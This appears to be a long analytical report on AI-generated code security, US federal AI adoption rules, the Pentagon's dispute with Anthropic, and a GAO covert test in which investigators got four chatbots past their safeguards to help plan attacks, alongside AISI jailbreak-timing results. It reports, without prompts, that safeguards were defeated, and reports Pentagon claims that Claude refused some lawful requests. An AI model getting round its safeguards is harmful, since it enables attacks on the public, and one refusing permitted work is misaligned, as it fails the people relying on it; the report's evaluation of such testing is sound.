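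Google's results show why people disagree about the trend. Between Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 2026, the share of answers that worked rose from 69% to 94%, and the share that both worked and were secure rose from about 38% to 66%. Because these gains were nearly equal, the share that worked but were insecure barely moved, from about 31% to 28%. A critic can say that the gap between working and secure code hasn't closed. Google could reply that working code is now much less likely to be insecure, since the insecure proportion of working answers fell from about 44% to 30%.

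The other developers narrowed the gap more. The table shows how the share of working but insecure answers changed between the first and newest main models tested.

| Developer | Models compared | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol | −17.5 |
| DeepSeek | V3 to V4 Pro | −9.4 |
| MiniMax | M2.1 to M3 | −5.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 to Qwen 3.5 | −5.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM 4.5 to GLM 5.2 | −4.6 |
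| Moonshot | Kimi K2 to Kimi K2.7 Code | −3.7 |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.7 (could be chance) |

The periods range from about five months to more than two years, so the table doesn't rank the developers by speed. OpenAI made its progress early. Its share had already fallen to about 10% with GPT-5 in August 2025, and was 13% with GPT-5.6 Sol, released eleven months later.

Cannavale, Recupito and colleagues are more pessimistic in *Smarter, but Not Safer*. They gave the same tasks to 12 models and found that the gap narrowed marginally for GPT and Claude Sonnet and not at all for Llama, the only open-weight family they tested. The two studies agree closely on GPT when each model gets one attempt per task. They disagree about open-weight models, where the larger study is more convincing because all five of its open-weight families improved.

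People independent of the developers ran these tests, so the improvement is better supported than most claims about AI safety. But the tasks are older than most of the models, and some may have been in the training data, which would exaggerate the progress. The attacks were also fixed rather than adaptive.

Models score lower on harder tests. *BaxBench* (2025) tested 11 models on 392 tasks that required complete server programs, and even the best models rarely produced code that was both correct and secure. A more recent study, reported by SecurityBrief, tested four models on 200 tasks. They produced working code 83% to 95% of the time, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation, but only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the flaw being tested. Checkmarx, which sells application security, paid for the study but said it didn't design the tests or influence the conclusions.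 A single percentage can't describe how secure a model's code is, since Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the four, gave working and secure answers at most 36% of the time in this study but 66% of the time in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues.

Veracode, which also sells application security, gives the gloomiest account of the trend. Its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) says security has "stalled", with an average pass rate of 56% across more than 100 models. That average could stay flat while the best models improved, if developers also kept releasing weak ones. Veracode's *Assessing the Security of Using LLMs for Coding* (2026) gives some support for this, since GPT-5.5 scored 68% while more than half of the models scored 50% to 53%. Models specialised for coding did no better than general ones.

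Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) contrasts these results with a success rate of over 95% for syntax. Code with correct syntax follows the grammar of its programming language but can still do the wrong thing, so this rate is a poor measure of whether models write working code.

### Why working code improves faster

If a program writes every message it receives into a log, one per line, an attacker can send a message containing a line break followed by a fake log entry. Anyone who reads the log later will see a record of an event that never happened. The programmer can prevent this by removing line breaks from each message. Nearly every model that Santos de Moura and colleagues tested, including the newest ones, usually leaves out this step.

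The program works without the safeguard, which probably explains much of the problem. Developers train coding models partly by rewarding code that passes functional tests, and the safe and unsafe versions both pass. Models also learn from public code, which is full of insecure examples. Cannavale and colleagues attribute the log flaw to patterns learned from such code. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) describes a study in which many models used outdated methods instead of Java's newer security features. Users rarely ask for security, and many wouldn't know what to ask for.

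The models often seem able to write secure code. When Santos de Moura and colleagues counted a task as solved if at least one of 50 attempts was secure and worked, the gap shrank for every developer, but programmers usually take the first answer that works.

The surrounding code also makes a large difference to security. In tasks that involved loading a YAML data file, 80% of working answers were insecure in Python, where the prompt imported an unsafe loading tool, but none were in JavaScript, where the usual tool is safe by default. The people who maintain such tools can therefore prevent some flaws without any change to the models.

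More capable models can even introduce a flaw. In one task, older models wrote code that searched for text exactly as the user typed it. Code from the newest main models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treats the text as a pattern, which allows more flexible searches but also lets an attacker enter a pattern that ties up the computer. Upgrading doesn't guarantee safer code. GPT-5.6 Luna, OpenAI's cheaper model, did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5 mini, on most of the 16 kinds of flaw that the researchers examined most closely.

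None of these studies directly tests the explanation from training. The best support for it comes from SafeCoder, a method that adds security examples to a model's training. It increased the share of secure code for the kinds of flaw those examples covered, and the code still worked. If developers rewarded models for secure code as they do for passing tests, the gap would probably narrow faster. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on secure code generation fifth in importance among the proposed projects.

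### Instructions, scanners and reviewers

The easiest remedy is to ask the model for secure code. Early work on ChatGPT found that it often wrote insecure code unless the prompt explicitly told it not to. It is less clear how much a general instruction to write secure code helps current models, because Santos de Moura and colleagues deliberately left one out of their prompts. Methods for making generated code more secure often make it less likely to work.

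Companies can also scan code automatically for known mistakes, but scanners miss flaws at such different rates that a clean scan is weak evidence that code is secure. In one set of Copilot programs, the scanner CodeQL found the expected flaw in 18% of samples, while people inspecting the same code found it in 74%. Another scanner caught 79% of the flaws that people had labelled.

AI can also review code. Anthropic estimates that an automated Claude review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. If the estimate is right, this is useful, because those bugs got past skilled engineers. But Anthropic is assessing its own product, and the estimate covers all kinds of bugs, not just security ones.

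### Twice the output at one company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that faster coding need not ruin quality. It examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. He and colleagues followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes that colleagues can review before merging them into the product.

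By April 2026, the average active developer was writing 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the level of early 2025. AI probably didn't cause all of the increase. The researchers' main estimate of AI's effect is a 1.46-fold increase, based on comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month.

Code quality did not visibly collapse. The company merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly. In the two weeks after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same project than a new feature.

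However, people were checking less of the code. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Slow review had been delaying AI-written changes, which took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merging. The company responded partly by automatically approving some changes.

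Review can be even lighter in open-source projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Google's statement that engineers approve its AI-written code is therefore weak evidence that the code is secure unless we know how closely they read it.

### Why reverts don't measure security

Developers revert a change when they notice that it broke something. The log flaw breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to revert the change that introduced it until someone discovers the flaw, perhaps years later. Even then, developers may just add the missing step, which doesn't count as a revert.

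For example, suppose developers revert 20 of every 1,000 changes because they crash the product, and five others contain hidden security flaws. If AI doubles the hidden flaws to ten, the revert rate stays at 2%. The rate could fall if people review less code and notice fewer problems. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts and quick bug fixes miss defects and security incidents, and claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality.

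The number of insecure programs also depends on how much code people produce. Suppose Alice uses GPT-4o for 100 tasks like those in the study by Santos de Moura and colleagues. About 30 of the programs would work but be insecure. If she switches to GPT-5.6 Sol and doubles her output, she gets about 26 in 200. If Bob switches from Gemini 1.5 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro and also doubles his output, his total rises from about 31 to 56. Whether better models offset higher output therefore depends on which model people use, though the numbers would be much lower for ordinary code.

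### What would settle the net effect

AI also helps people find and repair flaws. Anthropic says one of its models found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. The net effect on security depends on how many flaws AI adds and how many it helps people repair. Benchmarks can't measure this effect because nobody deploys the programs they test. One study of real projects on GitHub found weaknesses in about 30% of the code snippets Copilot generated, but it didn't compare them with human-written code, so it doesn't show whether Copilot made the projects less secure.

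A count of publicly reported flaws would also be misleading, because it will rise if AI makes flaws easier to find, even if new code is no worse than old code. A better study would take a random sample of changes from deployed software, some written by people and some by AI, and give them to security testers who don't know which are which. The testers would spend the same time on each change and record how many serious flaws they found per 1,000 changes.

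Researchers could multiply those rates by the number of changes of each kind to estimate how many flaws AI adds. They would also need to know how many older flaws AI had helped repair, how long each flaw went unfixed and how many people used the affected software. A company that labels its AI-written changes, as the one He and colleagues studied does, could make the first estimate for its own code.

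## The US federal government's adoption of generative AI

The US government requires most of its agencies to publish a yearly list of their AI uses, with details of the safeguards on the riskiest ones. The lists have many gaps, but outsiders can use them to compare adoption with safeguards for each use, which they can't do with surveys of companies.

### How much AI agencies use

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 11 agencies' lists of their AI uses. The number of generative AI uses rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110, so generative AI accounted for nearly half of the growth.

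The newest inventory, for 2025, lists 3,611 uses of all kinds of AI. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) calls this a 105% increase, while FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* puts the increase at nearly 70%. The two articles start from different totals for 2024. Government Executive uses 1,757, but the percentages in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) imply about 2,130, perhaps because some agencies reported late.

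Changes in reporting explain some of the growth. The number of uses NASA listed rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told FedScoop that it had started listing research projects and hadn't greatly changed its use of AI. Without NASA, the total still rose by about half. Many listed uses are not in operation. Brookings found that nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or had yet to be deployed, and agencies had retired about 9% of the full list.

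The list also omits many uses. The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use common commercial products instead of listing each one, so an agency could give a chatbot to thousands of people without adding an entry. The Defense Department is exempt from the list, but it told the GAO separately that it had 378 uses as of February 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 65 of the 126 active uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) in June 2025 were exempt from public reporting. Collins (2026), in *GAO Report Reveals Gaps in IRS AI Workforce Planning, Inventory Management*, adds that the IRS inventory omitted AI tools used in criminal investigations.

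For chatbots, the number of employees with access is a better measure than the number of entries. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the roughly two dozen largest agencies had each deployed a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. At least roughly 180,000 people therefore had access, though some may never have opened the chatbot.

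Low prices probably helped agencies adopt generative AI. The General Services Administration negotiates purchases for the whole government under a strategy called OneGov. Briefly's *AI bigwigs bow to US gov't demands on pricing* reports that AI companies offered virtually free access through these deals. Bob O'Donnell, an industry analyst, said the companies presumably expect to become embedded in agencies' work and charge more later.

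### What the rules require

OMB's director set out the main rules in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), usually called M-25-21. The strictest rules apply only to "high-impact" uses, in which the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action that significantly affects someone's rights or safety. The areas covered include access to education, housing, credit and employment, according to ML Strategies (2025), a consultancy. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, also lists critical infrastructure and human health.

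Suppose Alice applies for a housing benefit, and the agency uses a model to score applications. If officials decide mainly on the score, the use is high-impact, even if a person signs off on every decision. In that case the agency has to do seven things:

1. **Test the model before deployment.** If the agency can't inspect the model, it can ask it questions and study the answers, or send test data to the vendor and get the results back.
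2. **Write an impact assessment.** This covers the purpose, costs and expected benefits, the quality of the data, and the effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews it, and an official signs to accept the risk.
3. **Monitor the model in use**, looking for harm to the public and problems with performance or security.
4. **Train the staff who use it.**
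5. **Provide human oversight**, with a fail-safe where practicable.
6. **Give Alice a timely human review and a chance to appeal**, where appropriate.
7. **Let users and the public send feedback**, where appropriate.

When an agency runs its own tests on a vendor's model, the tester is independent of the vendor but still has a stake in the project's success. If the agency relies on the vendor's results instead, it is only assuming that the model is safe. None of the seven steps requires anyone to attack the system, so an agency could complete them all without trying a prompt injection.

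Agencies address attacks mainly through a separate authorisation process. Before running an information system, an agency has to authorise it under OMB's general policy on information security, and M-25-21 leaves that requirement in place. Ueland complained that acquisition and security checks often take so long that agencies end up with outdated technology. M-25-21 gave agencies 270 days to revisit their policies, including those on "continuous authorizations for AI", in which ongoing monitoring replaces occasional reapproval. This approach could speed up adoption and suits AI better, since a developer may change a model soon after an agency approves it, but how well it works depends on the quality of the monitoring.

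Agencies can also avoid the seven steps in several ways. Pilots are exempt if they are small and short and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must report the waiver to OMB and renew it every year. M-25-21 doesn't cover AI in national security systems.

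### Who met the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices for each high-impact use or safely stop using the AI. For its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, FedScoop asked 28 agencies about their compliance. The results for some of them follow.

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Says it has all the practices in place; lists one high-impact use |
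| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and pulled back four others |
| NASA | Says its one high-impact use has proper guardrails, but lists the independent review as unfinished |
| State | Met some requirements for two uses, with no appeal process listed for either |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use; its one deployed high-impact use doesn't yet meet every requirement |
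| Energy | Reclassified its two deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Gave FedScoop no answer and posted no updated inventory |

Labor and Veterans Affairs have the best claims to full compliance. The silence from Justice and Homeland Security matters because only Veterans Affairs has more high-impact uses than either. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people by photographing them. A partial government shutdown had restricted the department's work for more than 50 days, but it had known about the deadline for a year.

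Brookings found that more than 85% of high-impact uses deployed across the government lacked some of the required information about safeguards. That figure may not include every update from April. An agency may also have put a safeguard in place without recording it, but outsiders can't confirm that the safeguard exists if the field is empty.

The deadline led agencies to take a few AI uses out of service. Veterans Affairs moved four back to an earlier stage or retired them, and Labor said it had paused or discontinued any that fell short. Other agencies complied by reclassifying uses as not high-impact. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, part of the Energy Department, had classed Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Studio as high-impact, but in April the department removed that classification, which exempted both from the seven steps. The department didn't respond to FedScoop's request for comment.

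The new label may well be correct, since an assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. But M-25-21 sorts AI mainly by the decisions it influences, so its category misses risks that come from what a system can read and leaves them to the general security process. EchoLeak, a flaw that let an emailed instruction extract confidential files Copilot could read, was dangerous whether or not anyone used Copilot to make decisions.

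Agencies have determined that 110 uses presumed to be high-impact are not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that many agencies cited the "principal basis" test, which she considers extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, said the test could be a loophole, because people usually combine an AI's output with other information and it's hard to say which was decisive. Friedler would ask only whether the AI was part of the decision. Her test would cover more harmful uses, but also many trivial ones, and agencies are already struggling with the current number.

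There is less evidence that agencies have relabelled risky uses wholesale. Of the uses flagged as risky under the Biden administration's rules that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 85% kept an equivalent label. Thirty-two lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Waivers have been rare so far. FedScoop found one at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which skipped the independent review for a tool that searches documents for lessons learned.

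### What auditors could verify

The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration checked five high-impact AI uses at the IRS, which is stronger evidence than agencies' reports about themselves. The systems help decide which tax returns get attention. Executive Gov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026) reports that two had no documented impact assessment and the other three had assessments written under older guidance. Staff said they had checked that the data were fit for use, but four of the five systems had no records of that testing.

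The inspector general therefore couldn't confirm most of the checks, even with access that the public doesn't have. The responsible IRS unit said that as of July 2026, three months after the deadline, the Treasury had not sent it guidance on implementing the rules. The IRS agreed to finish the assessments by November, seven months after the deadline. M-25-21 says that agencies must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, yet the IRS described these systems as currently deployed when it agreed to this. The deadline puts little pressure on agencies if they can miss it by that long without switching anything off.

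Full compliance with OMB's guidance would also leave some risks uncovered. A panel of experts convened by the GAO identified ten privacy challenges in using AI. *GAO Calls on OMB to Address Privacy Challenges in Federal AI Guidance* (Collins, 2026) reports that the guidance fully addressed only two and partly addressed the other eight, including how to audit a model that handles sensitive information.

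### Pressure to adopt faster

M-25-21, which requires these safeguards, also tells agencies to remove "unnecessary and bureaucratic requirements" and to make adoption a priority. The two aims don't necessarily conflict, since staff who know the rules may be more willing to try new tools, but both need the same people. Collins reports that staff cuts in 2025 affected dozens of IRS employees who worked on AI, and the GAO found that the IRS had no plan for the skills it would need to expand its use of AI.

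Hiring is an example of how the pressure affects classification. M-25-21 covers employment, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants likely isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If a model's summary of an application leads a busy official to skip the application, the summary may have decided the outcome without counting as the decision's principal basis.

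The Defense Department has gone further, with a January 2026 AI strategy that puts speed first. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, found that the office overseeing responsible AI use in the department had problems with staffing and collaboration. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

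In February 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering national security and designated it a supply chain risk. The designation lets the Defense Department remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department. The government penalised Anthropic for refusing to remove some safeguards, although governments usually push developers to add them.

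Anthropic would not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), the company argued that today's frontier models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without human involvement, and that large-scale AI surveillance would threaten privacy. Hegseth wanted contractors to accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon said that Claude had refused some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. Its officials feared Claude might fail to perform a lawful task when commanders needed it.

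Two courts reached different conclusions under different laws. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled one designation unlawful under a statute that narrowly defines a supply chain risk as an adversary that might sabotage or subvert government systems. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation under a statute that covers any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate the operation of the technology.

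ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion, which found that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work the Pentagon considered authorised. The majority didn't doubt Anthropic's good intentions but held that the law depends on what a company does, not why. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had stretched the word "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended.

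The courts also differed over whether the Pentagon was retaliating against Anthropic for its opinions. The California judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. The appeals court said the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused the contract terms. When the appeals court ruled, the California order was still in effect, other federal agencies could still use Claude, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

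The Pentagon has a reasonable point about reliability, because a model that might refuse a lawful request during an operation is a problem for the people depending on it, whatever the reason for the refusal. But Anthropic had stated its two limits openly, and a customer who knows a product's limits can use something else for those tasks. This argument is weaker for the other refusals, which seem to fall outside the two limits and would have been harder to predict. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more national security work. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, to use AI on its classified networks, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors* (2026).

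Other developers may conclude that they can lose military contracts and the business of military contractors over a safeguard. That would give them a reason to drop limits the Pentagon dislikes, or never adopt them. It is hard to know how many will do so, since companies have little reason to announce safeguards they decided against.

### Will higher prices slow federal use?

In late 2026 the GAO's chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, predicted that federal use of AI would slow significantly over the next eight to ten months because of cost. According to Executive Gov, he argued that agencies have relied on trial periods and discounts and will soon have to pay full price.

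In a hypothetical example, an agency pays a promotional price of $1 a year for a chatbot that 10,000 employees can use. When the offer ends, the vendor charges $20 per employee per month, and the yearly bill rises to $2.4 million. Many vendors instead charge by the amount of text a model processes, which makes costs harder to predict. An agent working through a long task can process far more text than a chatbot answering a few questions. Thomas said that private companies had begun to cap their staff's daily AI use, and that the same was now happening in government.

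Thomas doesn't sell AI, so he is a more credible source than most, but this is one official's judgement, and the slowdown may not happen. If O'Donnell is right that vendors want agencies to depend on their products, the vendors might extend the discounts rather than lose the customers. Agencies could also negotiate better by sharing lessons from past contracts. However, FedScoop's *Agencies fall short on documenting AI acquisition best practices, GAO says* reports that officials at four agencies weren't prepared to share such lessons because their policies didn't require them to collect any.

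If Thomas is right, the end of the discounts will probably slow federal use more than the April deadline did. Brookings does list a risk-averse culture among the barriers to adoption, along with procurement, funding and a shortage of skilled staff, but few agencies reported stopping any use of AI because it failed the safety rules.

Cost is a poor substitute for those rules because it doesn't depend on how dangerous a use is. A simple model that scores benefit claims may cost very little to run and still do serious harm if it's wrong. Higher prices might limit the use of agents, which are exposed to prompt injection, but only because agents also happen to process a lot of text. Cutting costs can also create new security work. Thomas suggests that agencies run open-weight models on their own computers. This could keep sensitive data in-house, but each agency would have to install fixes that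 a vendor would otherwise have made for everyone.

The yearly inventory probably wouldn't show a slowdown of this kind, because an agency that halves its staff's chatbot allowance still has the same number of uses. Bills and usage records from before and after each discount expires would show the slowdown. If agencies published those records with their reasons for stopping each use, outsiders could directly compare the effects of cost and risk.

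## The GAO's covert test and other checks on chatbot safeguards

The GAO usually audits federal agencies, and its reviews of their AI depend largely on what the agencies have recorded. In spring 2026, its investigators instead tested AI safeguards directly by trying to get four popular chatbots to help plan an attack, without telling the companies. Senator Maggie Hassan, the senior Democrat on Congress's Joint Economic Committee, had asked the GAO to look into malicious uses of AI. The GAO released its findings on 18 November 2026.

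### How the GAO ran the test

According to MeriTalk (2026), the GAO used surveys and web traffic data to select the four most used chatbots as of April 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The results therefore cover widely used products, but not less popular chatbots or open-weight models that people run themselves.

After talking to experts, the investigators chose two scenarios: an attack meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. They randomly assigned two platforms to each scenario, so nobody could choose which companies got the harder test. The GAO identifies the platforms only by letter and withholds the prompts and techniques, which could help someone repeat the exercise.

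Every platform's safeguards reacted by refusing requests, removing information or suspending an account. But the investigators got past all of them using common techniques, and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours.

To check the plans, the investigators did their own research, visited sites and consulted experts. They changed some steps for safety and left some instructions untested. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that the answers contained mistakes, including a date that didn't match a scheduled event and inaccurate maps. The GAO still judged the plans largely viable, though it didn't claim that a real attack would succeed.

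MeriTalk says the investigators drew on outside sources and their own experience, as well as the chatbots, to produce the plans. OpenAI complained that the GAO didn't consistently separate what ChatGPT had contributed from what the investigators had added. This is a serious objection, because an investigator who can recognise and fill a gap in a plan may get much more out of a chatbot than a novice would. The GAO replied that its methodology gave more detail and that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack.

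Some reactions came too late to help. One company suspended an investigator's account after the testing had ended. Two others removed parts of the chat histories. The GAO couldn't tell whether these removals were safeguards or errors, but deleting an answer the user has already read offers little protection either way.

### What four successes out of four can show

The test found at least one failure on each of the four platforms, which proves that their safeguards could fail but doesn't show how often. The GAO agreed with Anthropic that the test covered only one point in time, that it had too few trials for statistical significance, and that its results shouldn't be used to rank the companies.

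If all four attempts had the same 50% chance of success, investigators would succeed in all four about 6% of the time, so four successes would be unlikely if the chance were much below one half. But the GAO tried each of the four products only once, so the result for any one company is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. The success against Claude, for example, could plausibly have happened even if only 20% of such attempts worked.

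The definition of an attempt also matters. The GAO counted an effort of up to 12 hours as one attempt, during which investigators could send hundreds of prompts. Kevin Walsh, who helped lead the work, said that one company had discussed more than 300 of these prompts with the GAO. By the company's count, a third of the replies were harmless answers, a third were refusals and a third steered the user towards something safer. OpenAI reviewed 325 responses and found three that fell short of its policies.

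If those three were among the 325, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's responses broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could then truthfully say that its safeguards worked more than 99% of the time, even though the GAO would also be right that they had failed. The GAO's way of counting is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker, who can ignore the refusals and keep the few useful answers, than to the risk from someone who asks a dangerous question once, perhaps out of curiosity, and then gives up. For that person, OpenAI's percentage is more relevant.

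The test also doesn't show how much the chatbots helped. Anthropic pointed out that the GAO had no group working without AI, so it couldn't measure "uplift", the advantage a chatbot gives over other sources. The GAO says that the information wasn't new but that the platforms turned it into viable plans "within hours, rather than weeks or months". It measured the hours but told the companies that measuring any speed advantage was outside the scope of its work. The "weeks or months" are therefore an assumption, though a chatbot may well save a lot of time.

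A controlled experiment could settle this. Researchers would give the same planning task to two randomly chosen groups, one using a chatbot and the other only a search engine, and experts would grade the plans without knowing which group wrote them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has made a similar comparison in biology. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for a group using only the internet. For example, if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the group with AI would have.

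That result makes it harder to dismiss the GAO's test by saying that everything is already online. But the result concerns a different subject, and planning an attack may depend less on technical knowledge than writing a protocol does. Someone with a feasible plan would also still have more to do to complete an experiment or attack.

### The companies say they have improved

All four companies said their products had become safer since the test. Most of the replies below come from FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) and Scripps News, and the details of OpenAI's retest come from IBTimes UK.

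| Company | Claimed improvement | Evidence offered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Added further protections | Its own statement | Asserted |
| Google | Newer models and better safeguards | Its own statement | Asserted |
| SpaceXAI, which makes Grok | Better training, moderation and refusals | Its own statement | Asserted |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra refuses more and offers safer alternatives | Its own replay of the GAO's requests | Measured by the developer |

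OpenAI offered the best evidence by sending the requests behind the 325 responses to GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, which refused the ones that had led to the three bad answers. The result is encouraging, but the test reused the same requests, whereas the GAO's investigators presumably rephrased theirs when earlier models refused. A fair retest would give new investigators another 12 hours with the new model and let them adapt their requests.

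SpaceXAI also said that it adjusts moderation by account type, and that paid accounts in the United States, which the GAO used, pose less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but an attacker in the United States can presumably buy a subscription too, so looser moderation of paid accounts could be a weakness.

Anthropic asked the GAO for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and strengthen its safeguards. The request is reasonable because a company can't easily fix a jailbreak it hasn't seen. Anthropic also said that it layers its safeguards because it assumes an attacker can defeat any single one. That design can still slow attackers down or deter some of them, but the GAO's result shows that none of the four companies had enough layers to stop a persistent investigator for 12 hours.

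The test has so far put more political than commercial pressure on the companies. In the replies that FedScoop and Scripps News describe, no company offers to withdraw or restrict a product. The GAO made no recommendations because it was examining private platforms, not federal agencies. Hassan, who is due to chair the Senate's homeland security committee, has promised an early hearing and wants Congress to pass safety legislation.

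### How long an expert needs to defeat the safeguards

The GAO tested each platform once, so it couldn't measure whether safeguards were getting better. The best evidence that some have improved comes from AISI, which measures how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single attack method that works on many different harmful requests to the same model. To count as a strong success, the jailbreak has to produce answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

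AISI compared the safeguards of two leading systems released six months apart, using requests related to biological misuse. An expert got past the first system's safeguards in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. Getting past the second system's safeguards required a new jailbreak and more than seven hours, about 40 times as much expert effort.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls this a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. That figure is misleading if readers take it as the general rate of progress, because it compares two systems in one of the subjects that companies defend most heavily. AISI does not name the systems or say that the same company made both.

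Safeguards can differ greatly between companies even among models available at the same time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a speaker describing this kind of testing says that the latest models from some providers take about 30 minutes to jailbreak, while others take about five hours. If AISI's first system came from a provider with weaker safeguards than the second's, part of the 40-fold difference would reflect the difference between providers.

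AISI published these figures in December 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). In a later test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) also reports about six hours.

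| System | Type of request | Expert time |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading systems | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Later of the two, released six months afterwards | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | About 6 hours |

In its 2025 report, AISI found much less progress outside biological misuse. GPT-5.5's result suggests that at least one company has since built serious defences against misuse for cyberattacks, though we can't say how much they improved without an earlier test of the same requests. OpenAI updated the safeguards after AISI broke them in an independent test, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked, so we can only assume that the update improved them.

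### Where protection is strongest and weakest

AISI's findings on how protection varies by subject help explain the GAO's results. The same model can take hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and far less time on other subjects. One reason may be that the company has built a monitoring program that checks only for biological requests. AISI also suggests that a subject with few innocent uses is easier to defend, because the company can block more requests without annoying ordinary customers.

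The GAO's results don't conflict with AISI's. AISI found that the best defences had improved, while the GAO found that the most popular products still had weaker areas. The GAO's investigators succeeded with common techniques in two scenarios, both outside biology. AISI's results would lead us to expect this even if the companies' defences against biological misuse had become much stronger.

Open-weight models are harder to protect on any subject because users can remove the safeguards. AISI reports early evidence that leaving harmful material out of the training data can prevent a model from learning dangerous skills while preserving useful ones, but it isn't yet clear how precisely this works.

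AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by the time of its report. Its measurements in the two biology tests meet the highest grade of evidence because outsiders attacked the safeguards and designed a new attack when the known ones didn't work. They demonstrate that the later system was harder to break than the earlier one, but that seven hours of skilled work was enough to break it.

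Whether seven hours is a lot depends on the attacker. AISI expects a novice would take far longer to develop a similar attack, so the safeguard may stop many people who would otherwise cause harm. But a well-funded group could easily pay an expert for a day's work, and if someone spends seven hours finding a jailbreak and posts it online, others may need only a few minutes to copy it. The ten-minute attack was quick because the weakness was already public.

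Expert time therefore measures the effort required of whoever finds a jailbreak first. To know how well the public is protected, we would also need to know how quickly the developer notices and blocks it. Automation may also reduce the first attacker's effort. AISI announced in February 2026 that it had automated the search for universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems.

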